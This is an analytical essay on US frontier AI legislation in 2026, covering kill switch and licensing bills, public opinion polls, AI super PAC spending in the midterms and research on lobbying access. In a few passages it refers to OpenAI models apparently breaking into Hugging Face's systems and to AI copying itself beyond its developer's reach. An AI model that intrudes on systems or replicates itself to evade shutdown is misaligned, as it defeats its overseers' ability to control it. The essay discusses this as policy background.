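The break-in at Hugging Face was close to a focusing event in Thomas Birkland's sense, whereas Coxon's resignation only repeated a warning the safety community had been giving for years. Yet LaCasse reports that people familiar with the Senate's main AI talks told Semafor the resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill. If they are right, an argument can persuade senators when someone gives up a job to make it. ControlAI's briefers in Britain rely on the same effect when they mention Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Most newcomers can't do the same, because they have no such job to give up.

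### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The government would start with milder measures, such as limiting access, and reserve a full shutdown for the worst cases. Companies would have to report incidents and keep forensic records, including the model's weights.

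The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Companies could pay $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

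Lieu is a good example of the crisis theory. In 2024 he wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. The July incidents provided one, and his press release named them. The remedy, a kill switch, had already appeared in SB 1047 two years earlier. After Coxon resigned, Lieu said again that federal law needed one.

The endorsements in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also show how safety groups had learned to talk to Congress. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who in 2025 had discussed contingency plans for nationalising AI development, now said "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and promised that developers with good controls would ship products sooner. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a great step but said it left the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI to later work. ControlAI had combined praise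 with a warning about extinction in Britain too.

A shutdown power has limits that the endorsements don't mention. It is most useful against a model running in its developer's own data centres. At Hugging Face, the models had already reached someone else's computers. A system that has copied itself elsewhere might keep running after its developer turns off the original.

### The FRONTIER Act and its critics

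Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were already working on their federal draft before the July incidents. In seven weeks they turned its frontier AI parts into the FRONTIER Act, which they announced on 21 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) sets out three tiers of company, and each higher tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Added duties |
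|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Give a licensed independent verifier continuing access to records and assessments |

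A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

Very little of this was new. The 10²⁶ threshold matches the Biden administration's unfinished reporting rule, and the requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents resemble those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Congress thus took much of its starting material from state laws that safety groups had campaigned for. But the July bill would also have stopped states from adding new duties on the same subjects. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

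Safety groups split over the trade. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose analysis had helped opponents of the 2025 moratorium, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode considered it a step in the right direction but said important problems remained. Both remarks appear in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a document that naturally collects praise but also includes several reservations.

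Brad Carson was more critical in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He objected that the ban on state rules would start immediately and never expire, while the market of private verifiers would take years to build. The bill gave Commerce 180 days to write the main rules. Even if officials met that deadline, which agencies often miss, there would be six months with neither new state rules nor a working federal system.

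Carson's other objection was that the developer would be the first to judge whether its own model was safe enough. The bill's standard was that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. It set no maximum for that risk, so a company that expected its model to cure several diseases could justify a considerable risk of disaster. The verifier and the Commerce Secretary could intervene only later, and the Secretary only if the danger was imminent. Carson's group also pointed out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

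Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far. The group also made clear that it was willing to help fix the draft, which gave the sponsors a reason to listen. It endorsed the bill after they narrowed the clause to catastrophic risk. In her office's *ICYMI*, Rep. Lori Trahan said the group's "rigorous, good-faith feedback" was a big reason for the bill's strength. Legislators have good reason to flatter groups whose endorsement they want, but the text did change. Argument seems to work much better on sponsors who already want a bill and need allies than on officials who have no plan to act.

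Trahan went further on November 19, when she published a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. This version no longer overrides stronger state laws, which was Carson's main demand. But Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, is not formally on the new one, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan says the two are still talking. If he left because the bill no longer preempts state laws, the change that safety groups wanted lost the bill its most important Republican, and it will need Republican votes in the Senate.

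### The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks

The most promising effort in September was in the Senate, at least judging by the power of those involved. Majority Leader John Thune was in talks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. People close to the talks told Semafor that this was the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the midterm elections and that a bill might appear within a week.

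Aides told Roll Call that the senators' bill built on one from Thune and Klobuchar that a committee had approved in the previous Congress. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a report based on Reuters, the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

That last provision was a familiar problem. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee and a leading opponent of the 2025 moratorium, was not part of the talks in September. She told the Senate that a federal standard needed independent testing and "real safeguards", and she opposed overriding state laws with a weak one. In October she published her own six principles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Leaving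 her out was a strange choice, because the bill needed 60 votes. These senators were not newcomers, so newcomers aren't the only people who underrate relationships.

Thune himself doubted that the bill would get "any traction" with everything else going on. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, several of them told Roll Call, even though the subject was widely covered in the news that week. By 4 December, the talks had produced none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered serious.

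### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Two of those three bills came from members who had not been in the Cruz talks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about existential threats for years, and he already favoured putting independent monitors inside AI companies. The earlier briefings might not have led him to introduce a bill without the summer's events.

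The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

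SAFE is also the first bill to directly address the speed of AI development. The government's testing centre could require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Employees of the companies had asked for similar measures in July, but through an international effort.

| Bill | Who tests models | Power to stop a model | Status on 5 December 2026 |
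|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | – | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced 23 July with sponsors from both parties |
| FRONTIER Act, updated | Independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | July version sent to two House committees; summary of the update published 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate 3 December |
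| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |

None of the last three overrides stronger state laws, a complete reversal from 2025. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy stresses that Utah could set its own safeguards. Brad Carson's group took a risk in June by opposing a draft that contained real safety duties, and by December the proposed bills were much closer to what it wanted. The group can reasonably feel vindicated about the text, though none of these bills has become law yet.

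Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. For people who expect dangerous AI within a year or two, the bill would offer little beyond the emergency power.

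### Did the crisis theory work?

Events fit well with the first part of JohnofCharleston's theory, that radical proposals have to wait for a crisis. In spring 2025, the Center for AI Policy found that talk of pausing superintelligence research ended meetings. Within five months of the break-in at Hugging Face, members of Congress had proposed licensing, mandatory shutdown powers and limits on the pace of AI research.

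As the theory predicts, members also turned to existing proposals, but mostly their own. Thune and Klobuchar revived a bill from the previous Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that bill, which the two had published the previous autumn and which would make developers submit powerful models to the Energy Department for testing. The FRONTIER Act was nearly finished when OpenAI made its disclosure. An advocate's proposal therefore seems to need a member of Congress behind it before the crisis.

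Advocates of preparing for a crisis rarely mention that an organisation needs enough money to last until the crisis comes. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025. By December 2026, serious bills included licensing, emergency shutdown powers and private auditors, all ideas from its model bill. Nothing public connects the model bill to Schiff's or Trahan's bills, however, and people who think about the same problem often reach similar answers.

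The theory was least accurate about the final step. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in weeks, but it has passed no frontier safety law in the months since July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Kennedy was about to introduce another kill switch bill in the Senate that week, and that senators did not expect his bill or the others to advance.

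Industry opposition doesn't explain this very well. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September asking them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". A company can ask for a law and still fight each bill, but the most visible resistance came from political leaders. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. In 2001 and 2008, by contrast, the president asked Congress to act. All of JohnofCharleston's examples have this in common, so the theory may describe only crises in which the president wants a law.

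The president also had other tools. When Commerce wanted to restrict Anthropic's models, it used an export law that Congress had written for a different purpose, which Lieu's office called awkward. Hawley thought the administration was already doing some model testing informally. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, and report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The executive branch thus adopted one of the existing proposals, three months after relying on companies to police themselves. But these arrangements depend on one president, as Biden's order did. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its own procedure, with hearings and judges, the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe, and a president who already acts without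 those limits has little reason to ask for them.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. House Democrats, who take over that month, have discussed a special committee on AI with subpoena power. Lieu and Bill Foster are leading the push, and party leader Hakeem Jeffries is reportedly open to it. LaCasse reports that Democrats whose own committees already handle AI may be hard to persuade.

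## Surveys and elections on what constituents want

Most Americans worry about AI, yet Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. Practitioners would blame low salience, meaning that few of these people vote based on that worry. On this account, a newcomer who shows a staffer a favourable poll is using the wrong measure, because the poll counts how many people hold a view, not how many vote on it.

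### What Americans say about AI

In late September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

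The interviewers also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half gave that answer for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

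These are good numbers for the safety community, but respondents to this kind of question can call everything very important. Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred the careful approach and two in ten preferred the rapid one, so most favoured caution even when reminded of the usual argument against it.

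Voters don't agree on who should oversee AI. In the Fox poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and neither party had a clear lead among the rest. An advocate can fairly tell a staffer that voters want AI under control, but not that they are asking Congress to do it.

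It is hard to tell whether the incidents of 2026 changed many minds, because the February and September polls aren't directly comparable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The AP-NORC poll found 64% in September. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Among Pew's respondents who had an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so concern may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

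The gap between the parties may have grown. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. Different pollsters and questions could explain some of the change, but President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may also have influenced Republicans. Losing Republican voters' support would hurt a safety bill's chances in the Senate even if the national average stayed the same.

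### Which worries come first

Any ranking of people's worries about AI depends heavily on the question asked. Seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But only 27% of workers worry that technology will make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026).

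Respondents can rank electricity above jobs as a concern when a poll lists both. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. In the same poll, 37% would support a new data centre nearby and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 to respondents' monthly energy bills, and to 12% if it added $50.

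Gallup found much more opposition in May 2026, with seven in ten Americans against an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The gap between 28% and 70% is far too large to be sampling error. Part of it may be because about a third of Politico's respondents took neither side, and the two polls may also have been taken at different stages of a fast-growing controversy.

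| Worry | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Preventing it is extremely or very important for government | About 80% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Jobs in general | AI will cut jobs | 70% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A local data centre | Oppose one in their community | 70% | Newsweek, citing Gallup |
| Electricity costs | Biggest concern | 29% | RealClearPolling, citing Politico |
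| Their own job | Technology could make it obsolete | 27% of workers | Saad |
| Blackouts | Biggest concern | 24% | RealClearPolling, citing Politico |

"Human control" in the top row could cover a rogue superintelligence or a computer that refuses someone a loan, so the result doesn't mean that eight in ten Americans fear extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the poll, had both kinds of worry. His main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it, but added that he couldn't do anything about where AI was going. A legislator could offer Theusch something on job loss but would struggle to say what a vote could do about a rogue AI.

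Children's safety and scams are missing from the table because none of these questions covered them. The closest finding on scams is from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), in which a majority expected AI to put people's personal information at risk. For children's safety, legislators' behaviour is probably a better guide than polls, and hardly anyone in Congress opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

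People also give different answers to open-ended questions. In a 2025 survey, Pew asked those who thought AI posed high risks to society to explain why in their own words. The most common answer was that AI would weaken people's abilities and relationships, which few lobbyists are asking Congress to legislate on.

### Whether AI decides votes

The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states at the November 2026 midterm elections. About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, PBS News reported on election day (*AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That left roughly three in ten for every other issue, including AI. In a Gallup poll just before the election, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

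Such lists probably understate how much AI mattered, because someone who expects to lose a job to AI, or who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill, would naturally answer "the economy". These near-term worries may therefore be more salient than they look. There is no similar reason to think that the lists understate concern about catastrophic risk, since someone who fears human extinction would not give that answer.

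Representative Bill Foster, who is pressing for a House committee on AI, said that AI is "consistently one of the top issues — if not the top issue" for voters at home, LaCasse reports. Brad Carson, by contrast, said that AI isn't at the top of voters' minds. Foster is a physicist with a long interest in the subject, so the people who come to talk to him may bring it up more than most voters would.

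*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a LessWrong post by Kuperman, gives examples of popular policies with low salience that have stalled. Majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and more have opposed than supported the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but the ban and the embargo both remain in federal law. Kuperman concludes that politicians won't regulate AI strictly until their seats depend on it. The examples are hand-picked, but they show that public agreement can last for decades without changing federal law. Kuperman leaves out the more hopeful fact that many states legalised marijuana while Congress did nothing, much as California and New York moved first on frontier AI.

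### How well officials know their voters

Practitioners often advise newcomers to ask staff what matters in the district, which is good advice only if staff know. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), the political scientists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested whether they do. In 2016 the researchers asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors to estimate how many of their constituents supported each of five policies, including background checks for gun buyers, a higher minimum wage and limits on carbon dioxide. They then compared the guesses with estimates of opinion in each district or state based on a large national survey.

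The staffers were often badly wrong about what constituents wanted, generally thinking them more conservative than they were. Nearly all underestimated local support for background checks. They tended to assume that constituents agreed with them, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information judged public opinion less accurately. This suggests that an office that hears mostly from technology companies could easily overestimate its voters' enthusiasm for AI.

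Only 101 staffers took part, about one in ten of those invited, and none of the questions was about AI. But Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira surveyed lobbyists, civil servants and other unelected people in politics for *The People Think What I Think* (2024), and found that they also projected their own opinions onto the public, though their errors did not consistently lean to the right. Newcomers presumably do this too, and those who think about extinction all day are likely to overestimate how often other people think about it.

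These studies tested whether political insiders know what voters think, but not whether they know which views voters will act on. A chief of staff might guess that half the district wants AI rules when the true figure is 80%, and still be right that nobody will switch parties over it. It would therefore make sense to trust staff more about what their boss fears than about how many voters hold a view. A newcomer could bring them a good poll of the district, which they probably don't have. National polls can't replace one, since 2,140 adults spread over 435 House districts is about five people per district. Field experiments would be needed to learn whether such a poll changes what a legislator does.

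There seems to be no comparable public survey of congressional staff about AI. The closest is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang, which surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also some benefits, such as innovation. Democrats supported regulation in both years, while a majority of Republicans did so only in 2023.

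Those answers date from 2023, when AI was a distant subject for most towns. Local governments have since had to decide whether to let companies build data centres. In October 2026, for instance, people protested against one outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey. An official who felt uninformed about AI three years ago may now face a crowd of voters with firm views, mostly about water and electricity. The change among Republican officials may not have lasted, given how Republican voters' opinions have changed.

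### The super PACs

Both sides of the argument over AI rules spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, an industry-backed network, favors light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

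Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to oppose it, and hoped to raise $50 million. Carson told Roll Call that they would support candidates who favour reasonable guardrails and don't want to sell the best chips to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

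The safety side does not seem to have ignored voters in 2026, but two former members of Congress ran its largest network, so this is weak evidence about newcomers.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future and Public First put $50.7 million into the primaries, and Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of that went on one candidate, Alex Bores. The networks then mostly avoided close races, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future put its money mainly into safe seats, where a donation can win the gratitude of someone certain to be in Congress. It finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

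Democratic campaigns and their allies spent more than all this on advertisements against data centres, $140 million according to Newsweek. They presumably tested the message and found that it worked, so the spending is decent evidence of what professional campaigners thought voters cared about. None of the accounts of the election describes a comparable campaign about extinction.

### What the contests showed

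In June, Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, came second in the Democratic primary for a House seat. According to Sataua, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's figures. With over $40 million in outside money, the race was the most expensive House primary of the year.

The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could not reject it by choosing between him and Bores. The result therefore doesn't prove that the industry can end the career of anyone who regulates it, or that even $15 million can't make voters care about AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). As the losing candidate, he had reason to say so, but Leading the Future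 did spend millions to defeat him, and another advocate of AI safety won.

The table lists some of the other contests, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Contest | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
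| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures |
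| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it won no more than half of these races itself, and Bores, the candidate it backed most heavily, lost. A simpler explanation is that Republicans in close races were in trouble that year whatever their views on AI, since most of the Republicans whom either side supported were defeated. Democrats took both chambers, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

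Even in South Carolina, where Andrews ran against "Data Center Darline", nobody can tell which message persuaded which voters, because the same advertisements called Graham the president's puppet and blamed her for the cost of living. In Ohio, an exit poll by CBS News (2026) found that opponents of local data centres voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, but many of them may already have been Democrats. Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, mocks technology insiders for refusing to see the election as a verdict on AI. The insiders have an interest in denying that it was one, but the evidence from single races partly supports them.

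Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy and counted 13 "boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time, or 87%. To interpret that figure, we would also need to know how many of the Republicans who survived were boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were, we would expect about 12 boosters in any group of 15, so 13 would not suggest that boosters were more likely to lose. The scores are also rough. Newsweek counted Tom Kean Jr., one of the 15 who lost, as a booster even though the Center for AI Policy had endorsed him.

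Ballot measures are more direct evidence because people vote on the issue itself. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures that day. Organisers choose where to hold these votes, so the country as a whole is probably less hostile. Ballot measures also can't show how much voters care about data centres compared with other issues, since nobody has to give up a preferred candidate to vote against one. A proper test would compare how far the vote swung in districts with a planned data centre and in similar districts without one.

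### Starting from what voters already care about

Practitioners would probably conclude that advocates should begin with bills, jobs and children and bring in catastrophic risk later. Brad Carson's argument for joining the two agendas depends on the same idea. The usual objection is that the public's complaints can be addressed without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Before the election, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed. Politico's poll suggests that opposition to data centres depends a good deal on who pays, so if the bill had passed, many opponents would have got what they wanted, and the companies would have gone on training the same models. Advocates who had spent two years building a coalition against data centres would then have lost much of it.

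Data centres are also a partisan issue. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on AI safety and regulation, but not on data centres. On a scale where 5 is the most favourable to AI, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. So the AI issue that voters seem to feel most strongly about is also the most partisan one. A safety group that takes it up may gain voters but lose the Republican senators it needs.

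Children's safety carries less of that risk, as the coalition against the 2025 moratorium showed. Unlike an electricity tariff, it also fits into the same testing duty as catastrophic risk. The public wouldn't object to including catastrophic risk, since so many people already want AI kept under human control. But voters don't seem likely to punish a legislator who drops the clause, so advocates themselves have to watch it until the final vote.

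Kuperman would rather make AI risk an electoral issue, and promotes a presidential campaign for Dustin Moskovitz, the safety community's largest donor. A commenter argued, using invented odds, that if pressing ordinary candidates has a 10% chance of producing a treaty against superintelligence, and electing a candidate who would sign one has a 1% chance, the first is the better plan. Kuperman replied that advocates can do both, and that politicians won't listen until a campaign like this shows that voters care. But if Moskovitz ran on AI risk and won 2% of the primary vote, congressional chiefs of staff would remember the result as a sign that voters don't care.

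## Field experiments and lobbying records on access, trust and persuasion

Legislators who have seen a good poll of their district probably differ in other ways from those who haven't, so comparing the two groups won't show whether the poll changed what they did. Political scientists therefore run field experiments, in which they randomly choose which real officials receive a poll, a briefing or a meeting request. If the groups are large enough, any later difference in behaviour is good evidence of an effect. When researchers can't randomise, as with lobbyists' friendships, they look for sudden changes in public records.

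Most of this research concerns state legislatures, cities and subjects far from AI. It still tests claims that practitioners otherwise only assert, and it supports their claims about relationships better than their claims about argument.

### Who gets to meet the chief of staff

In summer 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted members of the House to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes how the group turned its requests for meetings into an experiment. The group emailed 191 offices, covering nearly every member of one party who hadn't yet cosponsored the bill. Each email said that about a dozen local people wanted to meet the representative or, failing that, a senior aide. The group called these people donors in 64 emails, chosen at random, and constituents in the other 127.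 All of them were both, and the emails never said that they had given money to that particular representative.

| Most senior person the office offered | Called constituents | Called donors |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% |
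| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" hardly affected whether people got a meeting, but it greatly affected whom they met. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps in the second and third rows, though it could easily explain those in the last two. The percentages are based on small numbers, with only five offices in one group and three in the other offering the representative in person, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

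By this standard, Orpheus did about as well in 2023 as one would expect. People without a special claim on an office usually get meetings with assistants and correspondents, so such meetings don't show that a visitor made a beginner's mistake.

The experiment can't show why donors got better meetings. Staff may have hoped for money, or they may have assumed that donors know more and care more about policy. It also compared constituents with other constituents, while many newcomers are strangers from a think tank. Representatives in the two groups cosponsored the bill at equal rates during the study, but only nine did so in total, which is too few to tell whether access led to influence.

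Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, looked for the same advantage in public records requests to cities in five states and didn't find it. The two results are compatible, because a city is legally required to answer a records request and a clerk can do it, while a meeting takes up some of a chief of staff's limited time.

The safety community has plenty of donors, but copying CREDO's email would be risky for its advocates. A staffer who has read that billionaires are buying influence over AI policy might take the word "donors" as confirmation.

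### What clients pay lobbyists for

Lobbyists have to disclose roughly what their clients pay them, so researchers can estimate how much a political connection is worth. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses the connection but still knows as much about policy and procedure as before. The lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior.

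Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes the researchers as finding the same drop in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. This suggests that the drop wasn't just due to some lobbyists winding down their work along with an ageing senator. In a column the same year, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at $177,000 a year.

That is a lot of money to lose with one connection, but about three-quarters of the revenue remained. Other contacts must account for some of it, and skill presumably does too. The records measure what clients pay, which may be more than a former aide's influence is worth.

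Lobbying records also leave out some of the trade in connections. *Shadow Lobbyists* (2020) finds that a lobbying firm's revenue rises by 10 to 20% when it hires former congressional officials who never register as lobbyists. A typical registered lobbyist brings in about as much, which is hard to reconcile with these officials staying under the 20% threshold for registration.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, examined whether lobbyists mainly sell expertise or access among some 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. Lobbyists who mainly sell expertise should stick to their subjects, while those who sell access should follow their politicians to new subjects. The researchers counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had given to the politician's campaign, typically about $500. When a politician moved from a health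 committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists were more likely to start working on defence.

The movement was slight. A connection predicted about 0.12 of an extra new subject in the simplest comparison, and 0.03 after controlling for fixed differences between individual lobbyists and politicians. Donations are also a rough measure of friendship, since they captured only about 40% of the lobbyists who had worked for the politician.

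Clients paid 8 to 10% more for a piece of lobbying if the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5% more if it included a relevant specialist. But specialists earned no premium in estimates of what each lobbyist added individually. Their earnings also didn't rise when their subject became busy, because clients mostly brought in generalists. The big lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even on biotechnology and nuclear energy.

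Bertrand and colleagues quote John Boehner, a Republican who later became Speaker of the House, writing in 2006 that many lobbyists were complete mysteries to members of Congress. Some were honest and some weren't, and without long-standing relationships "there is no way for us to tell the difference". On this account, members need a relationship with a lobbyist before they can use the lobbyist's information. The policymakers JohnofCharleston describes solve the same problem more crudely, by no longer listening to visitors they consider "not serious".

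But the price of expertise depends on its scarcity as well as its usefulness. Expertise in farm policy is cheap partly because Washington has plenty of it. In spring 2023 hardly anyone there could explain a large language model, and Orpheus got meetings by mass email. The advantage of knowing the subject should shrink as more people learn it, so newcomers whose technical knowledge got them meetings would do well to build relationships before then.

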